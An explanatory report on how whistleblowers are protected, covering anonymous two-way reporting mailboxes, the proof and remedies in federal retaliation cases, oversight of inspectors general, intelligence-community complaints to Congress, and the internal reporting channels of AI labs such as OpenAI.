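Investigators can't always question an anonymous complainant through an email account under a false name. The inspector general's office at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) warns in DISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* that it will not respond to anonymous complaints sent that way because it cannot verify the sender's identity.

A two-way anonymous mailbox gets around the difficulty by checking only that the person who comes back is the person who wrote the report. It typically works like this:

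1. The reporter opens a web page and submits her report without giving a name or an email address.
2. The software gives her a case number, and she receives or chooses a passphrase. A well-designed system stores only a scrambled version of the passphrase, from which staff cannot practically recover it.
3. An investigator reads the report and leaves questions under the case number.
4. The reporter returns, enters the case number and passphrase, and answers them.

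The system must also avoid storing connection data, especially the internet address of the reporter's device. Web servers commonly record this address, so the operator has to turn the recording off, and a hosting company may keep separate records. The reporter usually has to trust the operator's assurances about all of this. She can reduce that reliance by using Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays so that the website never receives her address.

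An office that never learns a reporter's name can't send it to the wrong agency, leave it in an open folder or decide that revealing it is unavoidable. Investigators could also have used a mailbox to ask the accountant who reported double billing which invoices she meant. After her demotion, she could have entered the passphrase to show that the report was hers. The main practical drawback is that a reporter who loses her passphrase generally can't get back in and has to start again.

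However well the mailbox protects a reporter, a company that manages its employees' laptops may be able to see which pages they visit and which files they copy. Using a personal device at home hides the visit to the mailbox, but it doesn't erase the record of what the reporter opened at work. In the invented example, the lab's logs might show that only nine of the 200 people with access had opened the safety file that month. AI labs have good reason to keep such logs because they worry about theft of their models. Attached documents can also carry hidden data, such as the name of the person who saved them.

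A complainant's writing may also identify her, because the report is in her own words and a manager may have years of her emails to compare it with. Writing in short, plain sentences reduces the risk, as does rewriting the text with an AI model, unless her employer owns the model and keeps a copy of the draft. Answering the investigator's questions adds to the risk, because each answer provides more of her prose and more facts that only a few people could know.

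Identity is hardest to protect on small teams. If only two people ran a safety test, a report about how they ran it casts suspicion on both of them, however anonymous the channel is. The reporter's best protection may be to wait until more people have seen the results, but she may not have time if the release is next week.

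## How retaliation against federal whistleblowers is proved and remedied

Suppose the mechanic's supervisor works out that she reported him, and the depot fires her. Confidentiality can no longer protect her, so she needs someone with the power to reverse the dismissal, and she has to prove that her report contributed to it. This is easier to prove than most people would expect, because federal law doesn't require her to show that her managers meant to punish her.

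### What counts as retaliation

Dismissal is the most obvious form of retaliation, but GAO's 2017 review of reprisal cases at DoD lists others. For civil servants, the law also covers transfers, decisions about pay or awards, any other significant change in duties or working conditions, and threats to take any of these actions. Colleagues who stop speaking to a whistleblower are generally not retaliating in the legal sense unless this significantly changes the whistleblower's working conditions.

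GAO estimated that, in the reprisal cases the DoD IG closed in fiscal 2015, 66% of the whistleblowers' disclosures alleged a violation of a law, rule or regulation. Only 4% concerned a danger to public health or safety, so investigators have had little practice with retaliation against people who warn of hazards.

### Who handles the complaint

| Complainant | Who investigates | Who decides on a remedy |
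| --- | --- | --- |
| Most civilian federal employees | OSC | The Merit Systems Protection Board, unless the agency settles |
| Employees of contractors and grantees | The agency's IG | The head of the agency |
| Service members | The DoD IG or their own service's IG | The secretary of their military department |
| Intelligence employees | Their agency's IG, or the DoD IG for defence agencies | The head of the agency |

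The mechanic is a civilian, so she would normally go to OSC. The DoD IG could take her case, but it mostly keeps civilian complaints that involve senior officials, retaliation for reporting sexual assault, or other high-profile matters. OSC can investigate, mediate between her and the Air Force, or ask the Board to order a remedy. If OSC closes her case, or hasn't sought a remedy within 120 days, she can take it to the Board herself through an "individual right of action". One of the Board's administrative judges hears the evidence. Either side can then petition the Board's members to review the judge's decision, and she can appeal the members' decision to a federal court.

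Service members and intelligence staff are in a weaker position because an IG can only recommend a remedy, and the official who decides whether to grant it usually runs the organisation they are accusing. Contractors' employees depend on the agency head for a remedy at first, but they can generally sue their employer in federal court if the agency head refuses one or hasn't ordered one within 210 days.

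An employee who finds this confusing can ask the whistleblower protection coordinator in her agency's IG office. Under the Inspector General Act, coordinators teach employees about their rights, including which office takes which complaint, roughly how long cases last and what remedies exist. They also help the IG handle disclosures and retaliation complaints promptly. The Act forbids coordinators from acting as an employee's "legal representative, agent, or advocate". The mechanic's coordinator could tell her about OSC and how to file there, but could not draft her complaint or argue it for her. She would need her own lawyer for that, preferably before she files.

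### What the employee has to show

The test for civil servants is in section 1221 of title 5, which appears in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. The mechanic goes first. She has to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that:

1. she made a protected disclosure
2. the agency took, or threatened, a personnel action against her
3. the disclosure was a contributing factor in that action

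The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most Board decisions, held in *Marano v. Department of Justice* (1993) that a contributing factor is any factor that, alone or together with others, tends to affect the personnel decision in any way.

Managers seldom write down that they are firing someone for talking to an IG, so section 1221 lets the employee rely on circumstantial evidence. She can show that the official who acted against her knew about the disclosure, and that he acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to conclude that the disclosure contributed to his decision. Lawyers call this the knowledge/timing test, and the Board has generally accepted gaps of up to a year or two.

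The knowledge requirement is harder to meet for people who reported anonymously. The better a hotline hid the mechanic's name, the more easily her managers can say they didn't know who complained. She would then need other evidence, such as a message in which her supervisor guessed that it was her.

Managers sometimes object that the knowledge/timing test is too generous, because an employee who expects to lose her job could report something to the hotline, make sure her boss hears about it, and pass the first step when she is dismissed. This probably does happen. But her disclosure must still meet the reasonable-belief standard, and an agency that was already preparing to dismiss her should have dated records from before her report, which would help it at the second step.

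### What the agency has to show

Once the employee has proved her part of the case, the agency loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Under the Board's regulations, this means evidence that produces a firm belief, which is a higher standard than a preponderance. No statute sets a numerical threshold, but lawyers sometimes suggest around 75%, which is adequate for illustration.

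The Federal Circuit set out three factors for judging the agency's case in *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999):

- how strong the agency's evidence was for taking the action
- whether the officials involved had a motive to retaliate, and how strong it was
- how the agency treats similar employees who did the same thing but aren't whistleblowers

A judge considers these factors together and can weigh a strong showing on one against a weak showing on another. In *Whitmore v. Department of Labor* (2012), the same court added that the judge must consider the evidence against the agency as well as the evidence for it. It also said that an agency with no evidence on the third factor may find its burden harder to meet.

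The agency has this burden partly because it has the records. It knows how it disciplined other mechanics, and the employee usually doesn't, though she can ask the Board to subpoena the files. In 2012 Congress also amended section 1221 so that a judge considers the agency's defence only after finding that the disclosure contributed to the agency's action. The judge can't skip that finding by ruling that managers would have fired the employee regardless.

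Proving that whistleblowing was a contributing factor in a personnel action is only the first step and does not settle the case. In its *Opinion and Order* on Anthony Salazar's appeal, the Merit Systems Protection Board agreed that he had proved a contributing factor through knowledge and timing. It set aside the rest of the judge's ruling, which had gone against him, and sent the case back for further proceedings.

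The same two-step test applies to contractors' employees, and California's SB 53 applies it to AI developers. Service members have had a weaker version, in which investigators ask only whether the commander would more likely than not have taken the same action without the disclosure.

### One dismissal under different rules

Say the mechanic reports the brake inspections in March. In April her supervisor emails the depot commander that she is "the one who went to the IG". In May she leaves a wrench in an aircraft's wheel well, a serious mistake because a loose tool can jam the landing gear. The supervisor proposes her dismissal, and the commander approves it in June.

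She passes the first step easily. She had good reason to believe her supervisor was falsifying inspections, dismissal is a personnel action, the email proves that the commander knew about her report, and he acted within three months of it. It doesn't matter at this step that she did leave the wrench there.

At the second step, the Air Force has solid evidence of the mistake. Its case on motive is weaker, because the man who proposed her dismissal is the one she accused, and a finding that aircraft flew with unchecked brakes would also embarrass the commander. The evidence on how the depot treated other mechanics is mixed. Of the four others who left tools in aircraft over the past three years, it dismissed two and suspended two. One of the dismissed mechanics had been suspended before, while she has a clean record.

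The judge decides there is about a 60% chance that the depot would have fired her even if she had never reported anything. The Air Force needed about 75%, so she wins. If it had needed only a preponderance, she would have lost on the same evidence.

Now suppose the law required her to prove a retaliatory motive. The commander testifies that he fired her because loose tools kill aircrews, and nobody can produce a document or witness to contradict him. The judge finds him fairly believable and puts the chance that he meant to punish her at 40%. She loses because she needed more than 50%.

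In a doubtful case, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The federal test will sometimes protect an employee whom the agency would have dismissed anyway, and an agency could fairly say that this mechanic might be one. That is a serious drawback when the employee is careless around aircraft. But a test that required proof of motive would let managers retaliate safely whenever they could find a plausible reason and kept quiet about the real one, and most employees have done something that could serve as the reason.

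In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court took a similar view of a law that uses the same framework to protect whistleblowers at publicly traded companies. It held unanimously that an employee doesn't have to prove retaliatory intent.

### What a successful employee gets

The Board can order the agency to put the mechanic, as nearly as possible, in the position she would have been in without the retaliation. That normally means returning her to her job with back pay. She can also recover medical costs, other foreseeable losses, compensatory damages and her lawyer's fees. If managers investigated her in retaliation, she can claim her costs of responding to the investigation.

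Before the case ends, she can ask the Board for a stay, an order that suspends the personnel action. If the Board considers a stay appropriate, it must grant it within 10 working days. OSC can also persuade an agency to hold off on the action while OSC investigates. It did so 44 times in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*.

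OSC obtains most of its remedies through negotiation. It asked the Board to order a remedy for an employee once in fiscal 2025 and not at all in the four years before. The threat of a petition may be enough to make agencies settle, or OSC may be avoiding litigation it can't afford. Some settlements are large. One chief financial officer complained to the agency's IG and to Congress, then lost a security clearance and the job, and later received $600,000. An employee at a DoD component received more than $160,000 and a two-year posting at another agency, and the component suspended the official responsible.

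### How often complaints succeed and how long they take

IGs have been slow to complete reprisal investigations. GAO found in 2017 that the DoD IG had missed its deadlines in more than 83% of the civilian and contractor cases it closed in fiscal years 2013 to 2015. The table gives the average lengths of cases closed in fiscal year 2015.

| Complainant | Time goal | Average length, fiscal 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
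| DoD civilians paid from appropriations, like the mechanic | 240 days | 608 days |
| Civilians at military shops and similar bodies | 240 days | 402 days |
| Employees of contractors | 180 days, set by statute | 285 days |

These averages followed an improvement of about 20% over three years. GAO has since closed all seven of its recommendations as implemented, but they mostly concerned record-keeping, reporting and performance measures. GAO's figure of about 85% for fiscal 2018 covers a different set of cases, so it doesn't prove that things got worse, but it gives no sign of a recovery either.

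The Department of Homeland Security has done worse. GAO reported in September 2026 that, of the 73 retaliation cases the department's IG both opened and closed in fiscal years 2018 to 2025, 39 took over three years. The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out slow cases that were still open at the end of the period. IG officials told GAO that some cases were complex, that they had few staff, and that they had focused more on thoroughness than speed.

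The IG substantiated 11 of the 73 complaints. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 30 days by law to decide on a remedy for each of the 11, and missed the deadline every time. Nobody in the department was responsible for getting the cases reviewed on time. By May 2026, five of the employees had a decision in their favour and six were still waiting.

The success rate for reprisal complaints depends heavily on which complaints are counted. The DoD IG closed 1,197 civilian and contractor reprisal complaints in fiscal years 2013 to 2015, fully investigated 103 and substantiated 12, or 12% of those investigated but only 1% of the total. The 1% figure understates employees' chances, since the IG turned away many civilians whose cases belonged with OSC. Contractors' employees have to use the IG, which substantiated one of their 26 investigated complaints.

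More recent figures for the DoD IG are sparse. Between April and September 2025, its own staff substantiated only one reprisal complaint, the Honeywell case.

OSC's reported times are shorter than the DoD IG's, but the two aren't directly comparable. OSC closed 89% of its complaints within 240 days in fiscal 2025, but that figure includes complaints it rejected soon after they arrived, while the DoD IG's figures are for full investigations. OSC doesn't publish a substantiation rate. It instead counts "favorable outcomes", which are mostly settlements and other concessions by agencies. It obtained them in 219 whistleblower reprisal cases in fiscal 2025, down from 257 the year before.

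The trend is clearer across all the prohibited personnel practices that OSC handles, of which retaliation is the most common among its successes.

| Fiscal year | Complaints closed | Cases with a favourable outcome | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2,382 | 310 | 13% |
| 2023 | 2,879 | 289 | 10% |
| 2024 | 3,768 | 318 | 8% |
| 2025 | 6,210 | 295 | 5% |

OSC obtains favourable outcomes in about 300 cases a year, regardless of how many complaints it receives. Its staff may be unable to negotiate more than that, or most of the extra complaints may have been weak. In 2025, many of these probably came from recently hired employees who had lost their jobs in mass dismissals and had no whistleblowing claim.

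Judges at the Merit Systems Protection Board decided 512 individual right of action appeals in fiscal 2025, according to the Board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). They dismissed 330. Dismissal often means that the employee filed in the wrong place, at the wrong time or without the right allegations. Another 88 appeals settled. The other 94 ended in a ruling on whether the agency had retaliated, but the Board doesn't report how many of those employees won. Across all types of appeals except retirement disputes, judges upheld the agency in about 88% of the cases they decided on the merits.

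The two-step test may be generous, but fewer than one in five of these employees got a ruling under it. The mechanic's biggest risk is probably an early procedural mistake, which is a good reason to have a lawyer as well as a coordinator.

### OSC and the Board since 2025

The changes since 2025 have mostly affected the people who apply the test. President Trump fired Hampton Dellinger, the head of OSC, in February 2025. A court reinstated him for a few weeks, during which he asked the Board to pause the dismissals of some probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two on the job. An appeals court then let his removal take effect. Jamieson Greer, who is also the US Trade Representative, a cabinet post, became acting Special Counsel that March and still held the position in May 2026. A senior counsel, Charles Baldis, acts on his behalf.

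OSC then changed sides and filed a brief with the Board opposing the probationary employees. It argued that agencies may dismiss them summarily for any reason the law doesn't forbid. OSC may well be right about how few rights these employees have, but an office that reverses its position within months of a change in leadership is a less reliable ally for anyone whose complaint embarrasses the administration.

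OSC also has less capacity for each case. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* shows that its staff fell from 129 to 123 during fiscal 2025, while new cases of all kinds rose from 6,251 to 9,820. That is about 80 new cases per employee, up from 48. OSC expected to have 119 staff in fiscal 2026 on an unchanged budget, and it told Congress that it faces "growing challenges" in meeting its statutory deadlines.

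The Board lost members too. Trump fired Cathy Harris, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while she fought the case, according to the Washington Examiner. The Board was then without a quorum for about six months, until James Woodruff joined in October 2025. Administrative judges kept hearing cases, but the members could not issue rulings. The Board had an even longer gap earlier, with no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022.

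In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President may now remove the heads of many other independent agencies at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the ruling put the protection of Merit Systems Protection Board members in doubt. A day after the ruling, the Court refused to hear a former Board member's challenge to her firing, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

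The officials who make the final decision can now lose their jobs over it, which matters more when the White House cares about the result. This need not concern a judge deciding a routine case, such as whether a depot commander overreacted to a misplaced wrench.

Some cases may never reach the Board. *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (Wagner, 2026) reports that four regulations move several types of appeal from the Board to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs personnel policy for the President. A statute creates the individual right of action, so a regulation can't abolish it. But that statute excludes jobs exempted from the competitive service because of their policy-making character. A January 2025 executive order revived a plan to move career employees into such a category, Schedule Policy/Career. Anyone moved there could lose access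 to both OSC and the Board.

The administration has also dismissed some employees by relying directly on the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In June 2026, the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear a challenge to these firings (Wagner, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026). If the court accepts the administration's argument, these employees could lose the protections Congress wrote for them.

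Some employees have given up on the Board. Liz Oyer, the Justice Department's former pardon attorney, lost her job after she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own a gun. She called the Board "a dead end" and sued for reinstatement, according to Wagner (2026), in *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*.

Most civil servants can't take an ordinary retaliation claim straight to a trial court, although contractors' employees eventually can. Democrats from Virginia have introduced a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if their agency disciplines them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement (Wagner, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, 2026). The administration was then considering a large expansion of such agreements. A watchdog had recently found that the National Security Agency's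 agreements did not comply with whistleblower law (Wagner, *Watchdog*, 2026).

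## Complaints about the watchdog or the people above it

Suppose the mechanic hears from a friend in the DoD IG's office that a senior deputy there told staff to drop her report as a favour to an Air Force general. She can hardly ask the hotline to investigate its own management. An intelligence officer with a complaint about the head of an agency has a similar problem, because the IG's findings normally go to that person. Congress has created a route for each complaint, but both routes depend on officials who may prefer not to act.

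### How the Integrity Committee handles complaints about IGs

Complaints against IGs go to the Integrity Committee of CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council. The committee has six members: four IGs, an FBI official and a representative of the Office of Government Ethics. According to its *Guidance and FAQs*, the committee can act only on complaints about IGs, certain senior members of their staff, and the two top officials at OSC. The complaint must also allege abuse of authority, substantial misconduct, or conduct that undermines the official's independence or integrity. The guidance gives the example of an acting deputy IG who cuts embarrassing findings from an audit because she hopes the agency head will give her the top job.

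The mechanic's allegation would probably qualify if the deputy reports directly to the IG. A complaint that a hotline analyst ignored her would not, because the committee has no authority over junior staff.

A complaint that goes all the way passes through six steps:

1. A programme manager reads it and decides whether it concerns someone the committee covers.
2. Representatives of the committee, OSC and the Justice Department review it within seven business days. OSC takes allegations of retaliation, and the Justice Department takes possible crimes.
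3. The committee, which meets about every three weeks, closes the complaint, asks the accused official to respond, or orders an investigation.
4. Another agency's OIG investigates on the committee's behalf. The law allows 150 days.
5. The accused official comments on the draft report, and the committee decides whether the evidence makes misconduct more likely than not.
6. The committee sends its findings to Congress and to whoever appointed the official, either the President or an agency head.

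The committee cannot discipline an IG or give the mechanic her job back. Like a hotline, it promises confidentiality unless disclosure is unavoidable, which in this case its chair judges. It also warns accused officials not to look for the person who complained, which matters more here than elsewhere because an accused IG employs trained investigators.

### What happened to 16,245 complaints

GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) covers the period from October 2020 to March 2025.

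| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints received | 16,245 | | 100% |
| Cases sent for review | 460 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Investigation reports completed | 15 | 3.3% | 0.09% |

The committee completed about one investigation for every 1,083 complaints, although some of the 15 may have begun with complaints from before the period.

GAO does not break down the 15,785 complaints that never became cases. The eligibility rules probably excluded most of them, because people angry with an agency often write to any oversight body they can find, and the committee cannot act on a rude manager or a refused benefit. At the next stage, OSC and the Justice Department take some cases and the committee closes nearly all the rest. None of the 79 cases in GAO's random sample led to an investigation.

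One would therefore expect a low rate even from a diligent committee. But outsiders can't tell whether this committee is diligent, because a single programme manager decides which complaints are frivolous. The written policy required a lawyer to check those decisions, but in January 2021 the committee's chair dropped the check without changing the policy. So if the manager wrongly dismissed the mechanic's complaint, it would stay in an email folder labelled "Frivolous".

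GAO also found long delays. It estimated that only 24% of cases met every deadline for opening and review. In 49% of cases, the Justice Department or OSC took longer than seven business days. The five completed investigations GAO examined took between 427 and 1,246 days, though GAO chose them for variety and they may not be typical. The investigating offices failed to send the committee 37 of the 90 required monthly updates, and the files contained no evidence that anyone had checked the investigators' independence.

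In four of the five investigations, the committee's final report differed from the investigators' report. In one, the investigators concluded that an official had more likely than not abused his or her authority, but the committee cleared the official without explaining why. The committee may have had good reasons, but because most of its members are IGs judging a fellow IG, it has a particular need to explain why it clears someone.

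CIGIE's chair, Cheryl Mason, accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations in a reply that GAO printed with its report. She blamed much of the trouble on the committee's design. It has no investigators of its own, its members all have other full-time jobs, and its small staff have no authority over the offices that investigate for it. This is a fair defence, and the obvious remedy is to give the committee its own investigators. The IGs at the Defense and Agriculture departments have their own specially trained investigators for cases involving senior officials, and three or four investigations a year could keep a small permanent team busy.

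The committee now asks the investigating offices for "fact-only" reports that leave out any conclusion about whether the official did wrong. This remedy will end the contradictions GAO noticed, but it may make matters worse because readers will no longer be able to see when the investigators thought they had proved an allegation and the committee disagreed.

House Republicans have made a more drastic proposal, to abolish CIGIE. In a July 2026 letter to Mason, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said it might take the job of investigating IGs away from CIGIE. Three weeks later its chairman, Comer (2026), proposed the abolition in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*. The bill would give several of CIGIE's functions to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which manages the President's budget, but would not replace the Integrity Committee. The committee advanced the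 bill before the August recess, according to POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt to Defang Watchdogs*.

If the bill became law, the mechanic could still take a retaliation complaint to OSC or report a crime to the Justice Department. But a deputy who suppressed her report without committing a crime would answer only to superiors and any interested members of Congress.

### How an urgent concern reaches Congress

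Intelligence employees often can't describe a problem to Congress without revealing classified information. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives them a lawful way to report such problems to Congress through their IG. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which mainly means a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. The term also covers false statements to Congress about such an activity and retaliation for reporting an urgent concern, but not disagreements about policy.

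The IG has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the IG sends it to the head of the agency, or to the Director of National Intelligence if the complaint came to the IG for the whole intelligence community. The director then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the IG does not find the complaint credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first notify the director and follow the director's security instructions.

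In the intelligence agencies, the director handles a complaint even when it is about the director. The director can obstruct it by disputing that the law covers it or by being slow to provide the security instructions. California's SB 53 avoids this problem at AI developers by keeping accused executives out of briefings on the reports.

The best-known dispute over coverage began in August 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence community's IG, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible, and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire. Maguire consulted Justice Department lawyers, who advised him that a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so he did not have to forward the complaint to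 Congress. Congress learned that it existed because Atkinson wrote to the committees himself. The administration released the complaint in September, under political pressure. The House impeached Trump that December, and he fired Atkinson the following April.

The director's office has since attacked Atkinson's decision, arguing that he relied on second-hand information and biased witnesses (ODNI, 2026). That might have been a reason for Congress to treat the complaint cautiously, but the law required Atkinson only to decide within two weeks whether it appeared credible. The White House's own record of the call also confirmed that Trump had asked for the investigation. Congress later gave the IG sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which should make Maguire's objection harder to repeat.

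A newer dispute involves a May 2025 complaint about the director herself, Tulsi Gabbard. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reports that the complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard of keeping the complaint from Congress for eight months on the grounds that it needed a legal review, and that her office denied this. On February 2, 2026, the IG, Christopher Fox, made the complaint available to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in Congress and the senior members of the intelligence committees. Fox wrote that the intelligence report at issue was the most sensitive his office had ever received with such a complaint, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster.

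Extreme secrecy could explain some of the delay. But three weeks later, Mark Warner, a senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking Gabbard by letter for security guidance so the complainant could meet the committees (Senator Warner's office, 2026). The public can't judge whether the allegations are true. Whether Gabbard missed the seven-day deadline depends on whether the IG had found them credible, and the 1998 law set no deadline for the security guidance.

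### The case of George Ellard

Under a directive President Obama issued in 2012, intelligence employees who allege retaliation can request an outside review once their own agency's process is finished. They ask the intelligence community's IG to convene a panel of three IGs. One of the first panels to find in an employee's favour did so in a case against an IG.

George Ellard was the IG of the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2014 he said publicly that Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the agency's secrets, could have raised his concerns with him. Two years later a panel concluded that Ellard had retaliated against an NSA employee who had made a disclosure, and the agency's director proposed to fire him. The finding became public in December 2016.

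Ellard appealed to the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent department, and a senior official there apparently reversed the finding. The reversal may have been correct, since panels can make mistakes and an accused IG deserves an appeal. But the three outside IGs could only recommend a remedy, and the accused IG's own department made the final decision. Either outcome would have given NSA employees little reason to trust the office.

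The NSA's director had appointed Ellard. Congress changed the law in 2014 so that the President appoints the NSA's IG with the Senate's consent. Robert Storch was the first to get the job this way. He later became the IG at the Department of Defense, where he didn't depend on the agency head but still depended on the President, who fired him in 2025.

### The dismissals of January 2025

In January 2025 Trump dismissed Storch and about 16 other IGs by email, citing "changing priorities". A president may remove an IG for almost any reason, but the Inspector General Act requires 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons specific to that IG, which Trump did not give.

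Eight of the dismissed IGs sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the IGs. She reasoned that the President could give the proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice requirement remains law, but a president who ignores it risks little. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would probably struggle to enact anything stronger.

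Trump had fired nearly 20 IGs by June 2026, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). POGO argues that the backgrounds of some of his replacements suggest that they lack the independence the job needs. Mason, for instance, advised the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before she became that department's IG. An employee with a complaint about the secretary might reasonably hesitate to take it to her, though her previous job doesn't prove that she favours him. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) also describes cancelled reports, deleted web pages and mass firings at IG offices.

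### How a funding dispute took hotline websites offline

On September 26, 2025, the administration told CIGIE that it would not release the council's money for the new fiscal year. The government shutdown that began the day the money stopped did not cause the cutoff. CIGIE draws on a revolving fund that does not expire each year, as Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) explained. The fund had about $29.5 million left over from earlier years, according to OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*.

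CIGIE runs Oversight.gov, which holds more than 34,000 IG reports, and hosts the websites of 28 OIGs. Oversight.gov and at least 15 of the OIG sites went offline, according to Government Executive (2025). MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council* reported that all 28 did. These sites carry the hotline links that the law requires. Some offices improvised. The Architect of the Capitol's IG, for example, put up a bare page with its hotline details. The telephone lines may have kept working, but an employee who had never used a hotline would have had trouble finding the number.

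OMB defended the decision by saying IGs had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". If that is true of some IGs, it is a reason to protect the Integrity Committee, which takes complaints against IGs through CIGIE's website and pays for its investigations from CIGIE's fund. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, asked OMB how federal employees could still file such complaints.

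Senators Collins and Grassley, both senior Republicans, also objected, telling OMB that it alone would be responsible for any harm because Congress had already provided the money. In November OMB released $4,287,000, enough to last until January 30, 2026, and announced a review of CIGIE's activities. CIGIE was still operating in the summer of 2026, when the House committee moved to abolish it.

### The effect on reporting

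Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that lawmakers from both parties predicted the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. POGO acknowledges in *The Administration's Latest Attack on Oversight* that nobody knows how many disclosures reach IGs through the websites that went down.

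Annual complaint totals are a poor measure of employees' willingness to report, because events that frighten some employees into silence give others more to complain about. For example, OSC's cases surged during the mass dismissals of 2025, and that increase could easily hide a fall in reports about senior officials.

The website outage would allow a better test, because it affected only the offices whose sites CIGIE hosts, while the shutdown affected the whole government. If contacts in October 2025 fell more at those offices than at offices with their own sites, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how many reports an office loses when its website goes down. The offices should have the monthly counts. The comparison would miss employees who stopped trusting IGs after the January dismissals, since they could have avoided both groups of offices.

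## The reporting channels inside AI labs

An AI lab's reporting channel doesn't depend on money the White House can withhold, but the lab can change the channel's rules at any time, within the law. Few of these rules are public. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026. Anthropic has published the part of its rules that covers breaches of its main safety policy. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only codes of conduct, brief statements and some survey answers are public.

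Suppose the invented researcher from earlier worked at a lab that had copied OpenAI's policy word for word. Her managers deleted a worrying test result from a model's safety file, over her objection, before releasing the model.

### Two tracks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. Former employees appear only in an appendix for EU countries, not in the general definition. Under the policy, contract workers should raise concerns with their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency.

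OpenAI sorts reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct is a breach of the law or company policy, or a health and safety risk in the workplace. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This definition is much broader than the federal test of a substantial and specific danger. OpenAI's examples include misleading outputs, gaps in the launch process and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. For either kind of report, the person reporting needs only a reasonable belief.

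The next steps depend heavily on which track the researcher chooses. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. Staff check for conflicts of interest and assign the report to a team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy, then agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI promises the reporter an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, though the investigation can take longer.

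At OpenAI, Compliance and subject-matter experts review safety concerns. OpenAI describes this review as not "a formal investigation in nature", and it has no deadlines. OpenAI promises only to follow up and to tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over.

A report about the deleted test result could go down either track. An intentional violation of a company policy on safe testing is misconduct, but OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework among the safety concerns. If the researcher writes only that the safety file is missing a result, Compliance could reasonably send her report for review. If she writes that her managers deleted the result on purpose and names the rule they broke, she has a good case for an investigation. But she may not know what they intended, and finding out is normally the investigator's job.

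### What a safety review decides

Compliance reviews a safety concern to check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on safety risks), or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

This would work well if the executives who approved the release had never seen the deleted result. Compliance could show it to them, and they could withdraw the model the same day. But if they had seen it and released the model anyway, the review could properly end by finding that the right people had made the decision knowing the facts, without anyone having to ask whether it was reckless.

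There is a case for this design. Researchers at a lab often disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and formally investigating every disagreement would treat colleagues as suspects. Compliance officers are also poorly placed to overrule a technical judgement. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate, and warns that a review won't always satisfy them.

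That is fair for most disagreements, but it fails when a reporter believes the leadership is knowingly taking an unacceptable risk. Only the board has authority over the leadership, and Compliance decides whether the board hears about the concern. OpenAI could fix much of this by letting reporters who disagree with the result of a review send their concerns directly to the board committee.

### Anonymity and names on the Integrity Line

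OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first, because people who already know the technical background can judge them better. But staff may go at any time to Compliance or to the Integrity Line, a reporting service that the Compliance team manages. The service takes anonymous reports and allows two-way messaging.

OpenAI states that it has "no way to access the metadata" that could identify an anonymous reporter. If true, this removes one common way of tracing someone. The lab could still narrow down who made a report by checking its own records of who opened a safety file, or if the report mentions something that only twelve people heard in a meeting. Employees also have to take the statement on trust, although an outside auditor could easily check it.

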